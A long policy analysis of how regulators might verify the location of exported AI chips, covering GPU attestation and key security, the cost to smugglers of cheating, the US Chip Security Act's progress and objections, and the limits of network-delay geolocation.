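A GPU can also fail a firmware check when its owner has not cheated. On some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, Nvidia repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off the bad channels. Nvidia's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory* warns that this changes the measurements, so a working GPU that nobody has tampered with can fail attestation with certain driver versions. A regulator that treated every mismatch as tampering would wrongly accuse some owners whose GPUs had only had a memory repair.

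The verifier also has to trust that Nvidia issues certificates properly. In the standard terms of remote attestation, which Imamura sets out, the hardware maker is the "endorser", which supplies certificates and revocation lists that the verifier accepts as sound. If someone inside the supply chain kept a copy of a device key, or obtained a certificate for a key that was never in a GPU, the verifier would accept answers from a machine that was not the chip in its registry.

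O'Gara and colleagues consider it safest for each chip to generate its own key and never release it. If a factory makes the key outside the chip and copies it in, the verifier has to trust that the factory deleted every other copy. They propose listing the matching public key and the chip's owner in a registry, so that a verifier could check each answer against the ownership record.

Whether the CPU has to be secure depends on the design. In the simplest location check, the GPU signs the challenge and the CPU only carries messages. A compromised CPU could delay or drop them but could not forge the GPU's signature. If the verifier also uses the CPU's attestation to establish what software was running, or that the GPU and CPU were in the same machine, then breaking the CPU's protection makes that evidence worthless, even if the GPU's key is still safe.

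### One stolen key and a flaw in every chip

Each GPU has its own device key, so a thief who extracts one key can impersonate only one GPU. A smuggler who has moved a thousand GPUs to Shenzhen would need to extract all thousand keys and use them to respond from Malaysia, because the registry lists each GPU separately. The extraction would also have to leave each GPU in working order, or the smuggler could not sell it.

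A flaw in the design or the firmware is more serious because every chip of that model may share it. Finding the flaw might take a skilled team months, but other owners could then repeat the attack cheaply, perhaps with software alone. This has already happened with CPUs. Asad and colleagues report that researchers used a combination of firmware flaws in AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors to obtain the secret that those processors' attestations rely on, and could then forge reports for them.

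O'Gara and colleagues suggest making chips to a wider variety of designs, so that a successful attack on one design would affect only a fraction of all chips. They also think the short life of AI chips, which they estimate at around three years, offers some protection. If chipmakers fix known flaws in each new generation, attackers have to find new ones. However, a wider variety of designs would take years to introduce, and a regulator that wants to check H100s today faces very large numbers of chips that share one design.

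### What revocation can repair

When a key or firmware version is no longer trustworthy, Nvidia can revoke its certificate, and verifiers will then reject it. Revocation works well for a single stolen key. Each GPU has its own certificate in the chain, so Nvidia could in principle revoke one without affecting any others, and no copy of the stolen key would then pass verification.

The copied key can be revoked only after somebody discovers the theft. A careful smuggler would use the key in only one place, and its attestations would look like those of a legitimate chip. The theft might come to light if attestations under the same identity came from two cities at once, or if an inspector went to the declared address and found an empty rack. Even then, revocation would not switch off the GPU in Shenzhen, which could go on training models without attesting again.

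If a firmware flaw has not exposed the device keys, Nvidia can release a corrected version and stop vouching for the old one. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* includes a status called CERTHOLD for the reference values that verifiers use to check firmware. An owner who wanted to exploit a corrected flaw would need to reinstall the old version, but the matrix warns that Nvidia does not support returning eight-GPU Hopper systems to firmware version 1.7.1 or earlier once version 1.8.0 or later is installed.

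A flaw that exposes the device keys is much harder to repair. An update can correct the firmware but cannot replace a key that Nvidia burned into the chip's fuses. Nvidia would have to either revoke the certificate of every chip whose key might have leaked, including chips with honest owners, or keep accepting signatures that a smuggler could forge. If it revoked them all, the regulator would lose its signed evidence for the whole model and would have to return to inspections and paper records.

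### How researchers rate the hardware

O'Gara and colleagues developed their analysis from an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They observe that chip security has mostly tried to protect users from thieves and spies, whereas governance has to treat users as possible attackers. They say that the physical security of current TEEs is "not designed to address threats from untrusted hardware operators".

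They expect some attacks to become easier as laboratory equipment gets cheaper, although the growing complexity of chips also makes a particular secret harder to find. They mainly recommend testing existing components against hostile owners, because the makers designed them with other threats in mind. They present no results from such a test, so their judgement rests on the hardware's stated design.

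One co-author, James Petrie, told Mulligan that the software update for location checks would not be much work for Nvidia. The two positions are compatible, because an update could be quick to write and useful against ordinary smugglers but still fail against an owner with a good laboratory.

Another co-author, Gabriel Kulp, led an earlier study for RAND, an American research organisation, on hardware-enabled mechanisms for export control. Kulp and colleagues proposed ways to license chips or limit how many could work together, but warned that the security features already in chips such as the H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" (quoted in Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). They also called for more research into keeping hardware-enabled mechanisms secure while an adversary has the chip. Since Kulp worked on both papers, the papers'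 agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be.

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Ansari places the use of GPU TEEs to attest to workloads in the research category, which is for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Ansari rates remote attestation as near-term if regulators build on today's commercial TEEs, but as requiring research if it has to resist a nation state with physical access.

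The same division applies to location. Ansari rates software-based timing as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and rates location tracking with strong tamper resistance in the hardware as needing research. Critics can fairly cite these ratings to argue that GPU TEEs are not ready to police a treaty, but not to argue that every location check should wait for new hardware.

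The ratings come from a review of published work, which chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. One reason for the low rating of workload attestation is already out of date. Ansari writes that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work across several GPUs, but by August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur were describing a Blackwell mode that gives up to eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, so this mode improves the outlook for usage attestation only a little.

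### The cost of cheating

Supporters of location checks answer that the hardware only has to make cheating cost more than it is worth, and that a smuggler with thousands of chips has to pay for thousands of deceptions. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. That is about $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, which is only a rough guide to how much a smuggler might be willing to spend.

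If a laboratory to extract keys costs F to set up, each extraction then costs c, and the smuggler has N chips, the average cost of a false identity is F/N + c. With figures chosen only for illustration, $10 million for the laboratory and $5,000 for each extraction, a smuggler with 100 chips pays $105,000 per false identity, at least twice what the chip is worth. The cost falls to $15,000 with 1,000 chips and to $6,000 with 10,000, and the latter is 12% to 17% of the chip's value.

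A high cost for each extraction deters smugglers of any size, but a large operation can spread the cost of a laboratory over many chips. Imperfect security may therefore do more to stop small smugglers than the large ones that regulators worry about most.

The risk of detection, however, rises with the number of chips. If each of N false identities has an independent probability q of being detected, the chance that at least one is detected is 1 − (1 − q)^N. When q is one in a thousand, a smuggler with 100 chips has about a 10% chance of detection, and one with 1,000 chips has about a 63% chance. The probabilities would not be independent if all the chips shared a flaw, because the same trick would then work or fail for the whole shipment.

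The strength of this reply depends on who owns the chips, and it varies across the three adversary settings from CNAS. In the minimally adversarial setting, the verifier can trust a large cloud company not to tamper with the silicon for much the same reason that tenants already do. Ansari expects commercial owners to look for software weaknesses and thinks signed firmware, secure boot and a hardware root of trust can, in principle, deal with most of what they would try. Existing hardware is probably good enough in this setting, and false alarms from repairs or poor connections may cause more trouble than stolen keys.

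A covertly adversarial reseller has to extract each key without damaging the GPU, keep decoys responding for years, and hope that no inspector asks to see the chips. Signs of tampering on the GPU may not help much if the GPU is in Shenzhen and the inspector is in Malaysia. The chip's absence is better evidence, so deterrence depends on inspectors visiting at least occasionally.

Imperfect security could make this kind of smuggling unattractive if there are also visits and smugglers have to extract the key from each chip separately. It would do much less if somebody found a flaw shared by every H100 and sold a tool to exploit it. Smugglers also have cheaper options than attacking the hardware, such as reporting the chips as scrapped. Once those are easier than extracting keys, protecting the keys better brings little benefit unless officials also check the reports.

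The reply is weakest in the openly adversarial setting. Ansari argues that even a government would find it economically implausible to attack thousands of chips one at a time, but gives no cost estimate. Ansari regards a compromised supply chain as the more serious threat because it could affect a whole production run. A government that does not mind being discovered can disconnect the chips and has no need to forge anything.

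An arms-control treaty would combine the difficulties, because a government that signed one might want to appear compliant and would have the laboratories to cheat. For such cases, Ansari recommends the standard that nuclear inspectors apply, which requires that tampering leave evidence an inspector can find later, not that it be impossible. Chips would need something like a tamper-evident enclosure, and inspectors would need access.

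## The objection that a location requirement is unproven and would weaken chips

Sceptics of today's hardware mostly want better chips before regulators rely on them, but the American chip industry's main trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), objects to a location requirement itself. In March 2026, John Neuffer, president of the SIA, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, said the association could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". In the full statement, published in DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*, he also warned that rushing complex, costly and unproven features into law could undermine trust in American chips worldwide.

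Opponents often combine three claims: that location checks do not work, that they give attackers a new way into the chip, and that foreign buyers would distrust chips that had them. These claims need different evidence, because Nvidia could lose sales even if the check were perfectly secure, and a check that smugglers easily defeat might do honest owners no harm. All three depend on what the law would require, which Congress has changed considerably since May 2025.

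### What the Chip Security Act requires

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas led the Senate version. The introduced House text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export, but it did not specify which mechanisms would qualify.

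A House draft from that July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by" and added a list of acceptable methods. A chip has to contain something to be outfitted with a location check, whereas an inspector's regular visits can secure it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee kept this approach in the substitute text that it approved in March 2026. The fullest later version is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the congressman offered to the House defence bill on 28 June. It accepts any of the following:

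- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements by a company that it can account for all its chips;
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that the Secretary of Commerce finds can show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

The bill's "attestations" are statements by companies, and no chip has to sign anything. American companies, their subsidiaries and others that the Secretary considers reliable can make them. An American company or subsidiary must also show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including repair and disposal. A large American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia could probably qualify, but a little-known Malaysian reseller probably could not.

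The Act therefore does not require a trusted execution environment (TEE). An owner could satisfy an audit with confidential computing switched off, or with chips that lack it. Even the clause on timed signals requires only "secure" software or firmware and does not mention a hardware key. A TEE would be a good way to meet that clause because it ties the reply to a particular chip.

However, the Commerce Department would choose among the methods and could set different rules for different regions and companies. A chipmaker that preferred audits might still have to support timed signals to sell to countries with a smuggling problem.

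| | Introduced text, May 2025 | Committee substitute, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, with a report to Congress at 210 days and proposed rules at 270 |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Enable reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | The same, as far as it fits the department's recommendations to Congress |
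| Duty to report | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The final rule must include a duty to report when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | The final rule may include such a duty |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Study within one year; Commerce must then require those it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may then require them | The same as the committee substitute |

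The introduced text required a licence holder to report only after obtaining credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or had been tampered with, so a company that did not check its chips would have had little to report. The committee's version required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped responding would therefore eventually trigger a report, which a verifier needs because owners can disconnect their chips at will. By June the department no longer had to include this reporting duty in its rule.

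Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by contrast criticises the committee's version as too slow and too lenient. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. An owner who had smuggled chips would have to bring chips with the right serial numbers back to the declared address. That is harder than hiding evidence, but an owner with a few dozen chips and a month's warning might manage it.

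The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, for the equivalent of ten extra staff at BIS. The estimate leaves out what chipmakers would spend to meet the conditions on an export licence, because the budget office does not count such conditions as a mandate on business. It therefore does not settle whether the mechanisms would be "costly", as Neuffer said.

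### Whether the technique works

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, raises more specific doubts than the SIA about the bill as introduced. It argues that smugglers can easily spoof methods that rely on a device's self-reported location or on the layout of the network. It calls timing methods complex and often unreliable for pinpointing a location, and says nobody has tested this kind of technology at scale.

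The criticism of self-reported locations is sound, but the main proposals do not rely on them. The criticism of timing is about pinpointing a chip, but the bill only requires ruling out prohibited destinations, which is easier.

The claim that a location requirement is untested has become harder to defend since March. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which the company will now require foreign cloud providers to use, already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Foster's account of Nvidia's private reply also suggests that a requirement is feasible. But the customers already using Fleet Intelligence had chosen to install it and had no reason to cheat.

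Some companies outside the chip industry think the technology is ready. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter backing the Act from firms including GeoComply, which sells location verification. GeoComply knows the field well, but it could gain business from a mandate.

The bill limits how far a requirement could go beyond existing technology. Every version directs the Commerce Department to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Huizenga's amendment adds that nothing in it directs the department to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. That answers the objection about redesign time, at least for the main requirement. If timed signals proved unworkable in some country, the department could rely on audits there.

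The wording of that hardware exclusion has changed, which matters for TEEs. The July 2025 draft excluded any "hardware-based" location check, and a lawyer might have argued that this covered even a reply signed with a key in the chip's fuses. The later phrase, "physical changes to hardware", more clearly allows firmware that uses a key already in the chip.

The Center also doubts that a chip's location would show who is using it. Even if BIS knew for certain that a GPU was in Singapore, the server could belong to Google or Microsoft, or to a Chinese shell company training a model on it. Huizenga's amendment would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of each chip's current user. Congress and the department are dealing with remote use separately, through the AI Overwatch Act, a companion bill, and a rule the department issued in November 2026. The inability to identify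 users from location is a gap in the controls, but it isn't evidence that smugglers could fake the location.

### Whether a location check makes a chip easier to attack

The Center's main worry is that a security mechanism meant to stop smugglers would also be installed in everyone else's computers. Nvidia sells the same chips to American and allied customers, so a flaw in the mechanism could reveal where sensitive government or military systems are. An attacker might also use the flaw to disable chips in hospitals or critical infrastructure. Flaws in older chips would be especially hard to manage, because companies already struggle with flaws in products that manufacturers no longer support.

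The fear of disabled chips came partly from the bill as introduced, which directed the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center took this as a step towards a kill switch. Nvidia made the same objection publicly in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone, but distinguished it from a control built into the hardware. When Nvidia first offered Fleet Intelligence, it was an optional download, the kind of software Reber accepted.

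The Center cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a back door that let the government read messages. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in it, and the project soon lost its political support. The flaw let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out, although the Center describes it as one that allowed unauthorised access through the back door. The episode shows that officials can vouch for a mechanism that turns out to be broken. For location checks, it lends more support to the fear that owners will cheat than to the fear that outsiders will break in.

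The main reply is that a location challenge reuses the ordinary attestation exchange, so the chip has to do little new to answer it. The landmark receives a signature but cannot change the GPU's settings, read its memory or stop its work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* makes this case for timed signals, and adds that chips already transmit a great deal of temperature and power data. That comparison is weaker because the data normally goes to the operator, not to a foreign government's auditor.

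Using existing functions does not remove the risk entirely. A new program would have to carry challenges to the GPU and communicate through the data centre's firewall. A bug in that program could give an intruder access to the server even if the GPU stayed secure. A central record of where advanced chips are would also be worth stealing, especially if it covered chips that allied governments use. Engineers can reduce these risks with established methods, such as keeping the program small and having outsiders examine it. Unnamed security specialists cited by TRT World think location can be verified without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality.

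Software also makes it easier to exempt domestic customers. Huizenga's amendment would not apply to chips in the United States, so a company could leave the location program off servers there. A feature built into every chip at the factory would be in those servers too.

The objection is much stronger against remote shutdown. An attacker who stole the credentials for a shutdown system could stop thousands of working GPUs, while an attacker who took over a landmark could corrupt its timing results. Congress has partly accepted this point. The June text drops the study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, and its clause on kill switches and geofences also covers anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The clause applies only to what the Act directs the department to do, and leaves the department's powers under other laws intact. If Congress later took up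 Foster's proposal for compulsory operating licences, the Center's argument would be far stronger against it.

### Whether buyers would distrust the chips

Customers can stop buying a chip without finding a flaw in it. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, argues that a tracking mandate would make the American government appear to be deepening its control over AI technology. Chinese companies would advertise their own products as "tracking-free", and some governments would choose slower chips that they trusted more.

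Flynn accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify location, and calls some allied governments' existing worries about American technology unfounded, but objects to the government's involvement. Engineering can't easily answer this objection, because a signature that reveals only a rough distance might alarm a foreign ministry as much as a real back door would.

Flynn also objected that the version then before the committee raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which customers might take to mean reports to Washington on what they were computing. The introduced text listed such methods among the things to study. Huizenga's June amendment does not, but it still lets the department examine any other method of preventing unauthorised use, so it would only partly reassure a buyer who feared usage attestation.

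The clearest sign of distrust so far comes from China, where TRT World reports that the top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as back doors into secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies that they could. The questioning came well before Congress had passed any requirement, which supports Flynn's point that impressions matter. But it is weak evidence about other buyers, because China is the main target of the controls and its government has its own reasons to steer companies towards domestic chips. No comparable evidence shows customers in Malaysia, the Gulf or Europe cancelling orders over location checks.

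Supporters reply that better checks would allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without them BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and generous licences, which allow more chips to be diverted. Huizenga's amendment calls for the Commerce Department to recommend looser controls for countries whose chips have security mechanisms, but does not guarantee any. Buyers in countries that now struggle to get licences might welcome a location check if it led to more chips, though buyers who can already get licences without one have less to gain.

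The Fund also doubts that buyers could turn to another supplier. It puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for a single Nvidia model. If those figures are right, Huawei could not supply even its home market, let alone customers abroad. This argument will weaken as Chinese production grows, and Huizenga's amendment allows for that possibility. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with the volume of foreign chips. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice.

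Flynn would rather have Congress give BIS more money and staff. Supporters of the Act also want a stronger agency, and based on the budget office's estimate, the two measures would not compete for much money. More inspectors would help with or without timed signals, and under the Act their visits alone could satisfy the requirement.

### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the substitute by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case gave the bill new urgency. Huizenga said the text had benefited from technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from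 industry (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

The full House has not voted on the Chip Security Act as a separate bill. Supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that senators moved in July to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to their version of the NDAA, and that Beijing denounced the move. The House passed its own NDAA that month by 216 votes to 212.

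After the November elections, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to become Speaker, said he would work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported at the time that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last senior lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He agreed on 3 December to attach all three bills to the final defence package, according to Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg, whose sources said the bills had changed little. Eastland says the Act is set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the final version seems to keep the choice of methods.

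As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not law. Congress has not released the text of the final package, and lawmakers are still arguing over whether it should cut off funding for the war with Iran. Senate Majority Leader John Thune has begun the process for a larger bill that could combine the NDAA with government funding, which runs out on 11 December (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). If the president signs the package at the end of the month and the June deadlines survive, the Commerce Department will have to tell Congress which mechanisms it has chosen by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year.

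## What network delay can show about a chip's location

Timed signals are the only method named in Huizenga's amendment that gets its evidence from the chip. The others rely on company records and inspectors, and smugglers are practised at falsifying records. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man accused of shipping more than $300 million worth of servers with GPUs to China under paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). A landmark in Singapore could have challenged those GPUs after delivery, and replies from China could not have arrived within a few milliseconds.

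That assumes that the right chips sent the replies, which depends on the keys stored in them, as Tee and Happel point out.

### The distance bound

The round-trip time (RTT) has two parts. The machines at the far end spend some of it, p, handling the challenge before the reply leaves. The signal spends the rest travelling, and it has to cover the distance twice. If v is the highest speed the signal could have reached, the chip's distance d from the landmark must satisfy

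d ≤ v × (RTT − p) / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows the chip to be up to 100 km further from the landmark by fibre, or 150 km at vacuum speed. If the processing time p is unknown, the landmark's operator can treat it as zero. This makes the circle on the map larger than necessary, but the chip is still inside it.

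Congestion and detours also enlarge the circle, so the formula gives the chip's maximum distance, not an estimate of its actual distance. This maximum holds even when the reply takes a different route from the challenge, because neither route can be shorter than the straight line, so half their total can't be either. The later IAPS outline warns that halving the round trip assumes equal speeds in both directions, but that assumption matters only for estimating where the chip probably is.

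### A chip declared in Malaysia

Suppose a company declares that its GPUs are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from one of them after 4 ms. If the signal travelled by fibre, the chip is at most 400 km from the landmark. If the owner had a faster link, the limit is 600 km.

The southern tip of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,970 km from Singapore. A round trip from there would take at least 19.7 ms over a perfectly straight fibre and at least 13.1 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. The 4 ms reply therefore rules out Hainan, and it also rules out some reefs that China occupies about 1,300 km from Singapore.

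A regulator worried about GPUs in Hainan or on the mainland could set the pass threshold at 12 ms. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal can travel at most 1,800 km each way in that time, so a GPU in Hainan could not pass over any link. A GPU in Kuala Lumpur needs 3 ms for the round trip over straight fibre, which leaves 9 ms for detours, network equipment and the GPU's own processing.

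Passing at 12 ms would not show that the chip is in Malaysia, because the circle also includes Cambodia, southern Vietnam and much of Thailand and Indonesia. A licence that confined the GPUs to Malaysia would require a lower threshold and a landmark inside the country. Even then, it would be hard to use timing to distinguish the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait.

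### Fibre speed or vacuum speed

Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum is safe because no signal can travel faster. An owner could in principle exceed the speed of light in fibre by using a laser or radio link, although converting the signal at each end would use up some of the time gained.

A chip whose owner reports its location honestly still replies through ordinary fibre, where light travels at about two-thirds of its vacuum speed. Calculating distance from the vacuum speed therefore makes the chip look about 1.5 times as far away as it is, even with a perfectly straight cable and no processing time. Detours add to the error. Brass and Aarne's IAPS report describes a packet that travelled from Moscow to New York by way of Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500 km. The detour and the slower speed in fibre would together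 make the sender look 2.2 times as far away as it was.

An honest chip passes only if its exaggerated distance is still less than the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory. After some experiments with real network times, Brass and Aarne thought it likely that honest chips would fail the vacuum test quite often, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". They don't say which landmarks or routes they tried, so a regulator couldn't use that figure for planning. The rate will vary greatly from place to place, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur could pass even if its distance were greatly exaggerated, while a small exaggeration could make a chip in Seoul fail.

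Brass and Aarne use the fibre figure in their calculations and keep the vacuum figure as a fallback in case owners start using faster links. This is reasonable against ordinary smugglers, but the conclusion drawn from a pass then depends on the assumption that the owner has no faster link, as well as on the physical limit on signal speed.

### The Osaka measurements

The numbers behind Brass and Aarne's Japanese example show how much this choice can matter. They used measured average one-way times between data centres.

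| Where the chip is | One-way time to Osaka | Round trip | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

They give only the fibre distances. The Tokyo chip's 933 km circle excludes China but reaches North Korea. They consider it extremely unlikely that a chip in North Korea could communicate with Osaka that quickly, because the country is so poorly connected.

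The Tokyo chip passes by a smaller margin than the distance to Shanghai suggests. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, but the nearest Chinese territory, the eastern tip of Jilin province, is only about 960 km away. An extra quarter of a millisecond on the round trip would extend the circle across the border. If the radius is calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum, the circle includes Shanghai even without that delay, so a chip that really is in Tokyo would fail.

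A landmark in Tokyo would largely solve the problem, and Brass and Aarne left one out only for the sake of the exercise. Their measurements are also averages, whereas a real check would use the fastest of several replies. But the measurements come from ordinary network traffic between data centres, so they don't include the time a GPU would take to sign a reply. The example is good evidence that a quick reply can distinguish Tokyo from Shanghai, but not that an H100 could reply quickly enough.

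### What a slow reply means

A slow reply sometimes gives no information about distance. Brass and Aarne give an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai. By the fibre formula, that allows a distance of up to 35,600 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. The average between Seoul and Bratislava is slightly shorter, about 349 ms, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away.

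The owner can also slow a reply deliberately, so although a fast reply shows that the machine is near the landmark, a slow one does not show that it is far away. Alpay and Alpay (2026) therefore call round-trip time one-sided evidence in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, which uses network timing to check where rented GPUs are.

A landmark inside China would be of limited use for detecting smuggled chips. A 1 ms reply to a server in Shanghai would prove that the chip was in or near the city, but a smuggler could hide this by delaying every reply by 50 ms. A smuggler in China could not make the chip reply quickly to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, unless something closer to the landmark could answer for it.

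IAPS defines verification as obtaining information that determines, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. A fast reply can provide that information for one kind of violation, but a slow reply is inconclusive, so the regulator needs a rule for chips that reply slowly. If the rule accepts these chips, a smuggler can avoid detection just by adding delay. If it treats them as smuggled, it may punish half the honest owners in a region with poor connections.

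The sensible response to a failed check is to investigate, but the number of investigations depends on how often honest sites fail. In an invented example, a regulator checks 1,000 data centres, and the chips declared at 20 of them are really in China. All 20 fail. If half of the honest sites also fail, the regulator has 510 sites to investigate, and about 4% of them have chips in China. If only 5% of the honest sites fail, it has 69 to investigate, and 29% have chips in China. A slow reply is therefore much stronger grounds for suspicion where honest chips nearly always answer quickly.

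The example counts data centres rather than chips because GPUs in the same building usually share a network connection. A bad route will tend to make them all fail together, so measuring a thousand chips over that route won't give a thousand independent results. For the same reason, one better-placed landmark could let all thousand pass.

### Sites close to a border

For example, a GPU and the landmark might both be in Gdańsk, about 100 km from Russian territory in Kaliningrad. A reply from Kaliningrad would take at least 1 ms by straight fibre or 0.67 ms at vacuum speed. If the GPU in Gdańsk replies in 1.5 ms, the delay shows only that it is within 150 km of the landmark, assuming straight fibre, or 225 km, assuming vacuum speed. Both ranges include part of Kaliningrad, so the regulator can't tell which side of the border the chip is on.

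More measurements would help only if one of the replies came back much faster. The fastest reply in Alpay and Alpay's test of a rented B200 took 0.79 ms. A reply that fast would be barely fast enough to clear a chip in Gdańsk on the fibre figure, and too slow on the vacuum figure. That time also didn't include producing a signature on the GPU.

For data centres close to a restricted country, the IAPS outline suggests using more landmarks, or satellite positioning with signals that a receiver can authenticate, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. Authentication would make signals harder to forge, but the owner would have to install an antenna and connect it to equipment the verifier trusted. Brass and Aarne caution that even encrypted satellite signals might be open to replay, depending on the system. An inspector's visit may be simpler if there are only a few such sites.

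### Where to put the landmarks

Brass and Aarne describe a place as covered if it is further from the nearest restricted territory than the largest distance the timing allows. In practice, the landmark's distance from that territory sets the threshold, and the honest chip has to be close enough to the landmark, and well enough connected, to meet it.

They think several landmarks would probably be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe, which are mostly far from China and Russia. In East Asia, eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, one landmark might cover only a large city or small region. The IAPS outline identifies Taiwan and South Korea as needing especially dense coverage.

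The map is only a rough guide, because traffic between two buildings in the same city may pass through another country. The outline notes that internet providers in less developed regions sometimes route domestic traffic abroad. It recommends putting landmarks in data centres with direct connections to the providers that chip owners use, and advises against sites that rely on a cloud company's private backbone, which can add delay. Before renting servers, a regulator would therefore do well to measure routes to the data centres it expects to check. The landmarks for Nvidia's own location tool are servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

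Landmarks also have to be where the regulator thinks they are. In Alpay and Alpay's B200 test, one of 169 measuring devices reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its distant registered location. They concluded that the registered location was wrong and discarded the reading. The mistake was easy to spot with 168 other readings to compare. With only two or three landmarks, the same mistake could have cleared a chip in the wrong country or raised an alarm over one that was where its owner said it was.

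### Calibrated estimates and private links

The physical bound is often too loose to be useful, so many researchers replace it with a calibrated estimate. In the method the IAPS outline favours, from Sheng and colleagues (2024), landmarks measure the delays between one another, and a curve of distance against delay is drawn so that about 95% of the observed points fall below it. If a typical 10 ms round trip in some region covers no more than 600 km, the curve can set the limit at 600 km, whereas the fibre formula would set it at 1,000 km.

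The smaller circle is not a physical limit, so the chip may be outside it. About one pair of landmarks in 20 was further apart than the curve allows, even though nobody was cheating. The curve also describes ordinary internet traffic, so a chip on a private fibre line may reply sooner than the curve predicts and seem closer to the landmark than it is.

In the Shanghai measurement, ordinary traffic took 24.24 ms to reach Osaka, but light would need only about 6.8 ms over a straight fibre of the same 1,360 km. A curve based on ordinary traffic between the two cities could therefore give a badly wrong distance for a chip with a much faster line. The fibre formula avoids this error because it already assumes the straightest and emptiest cable possible.

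Brass and Aarne found that most research on network location assumes that no private links are used, often without stating this assumption. They also found that nobody had calculated how far such links could shift a location estimate, and they did not settle the question themselves. Until someone does, calibrated estimates are better suited to choosing which sites to check first than to ruling a site out.

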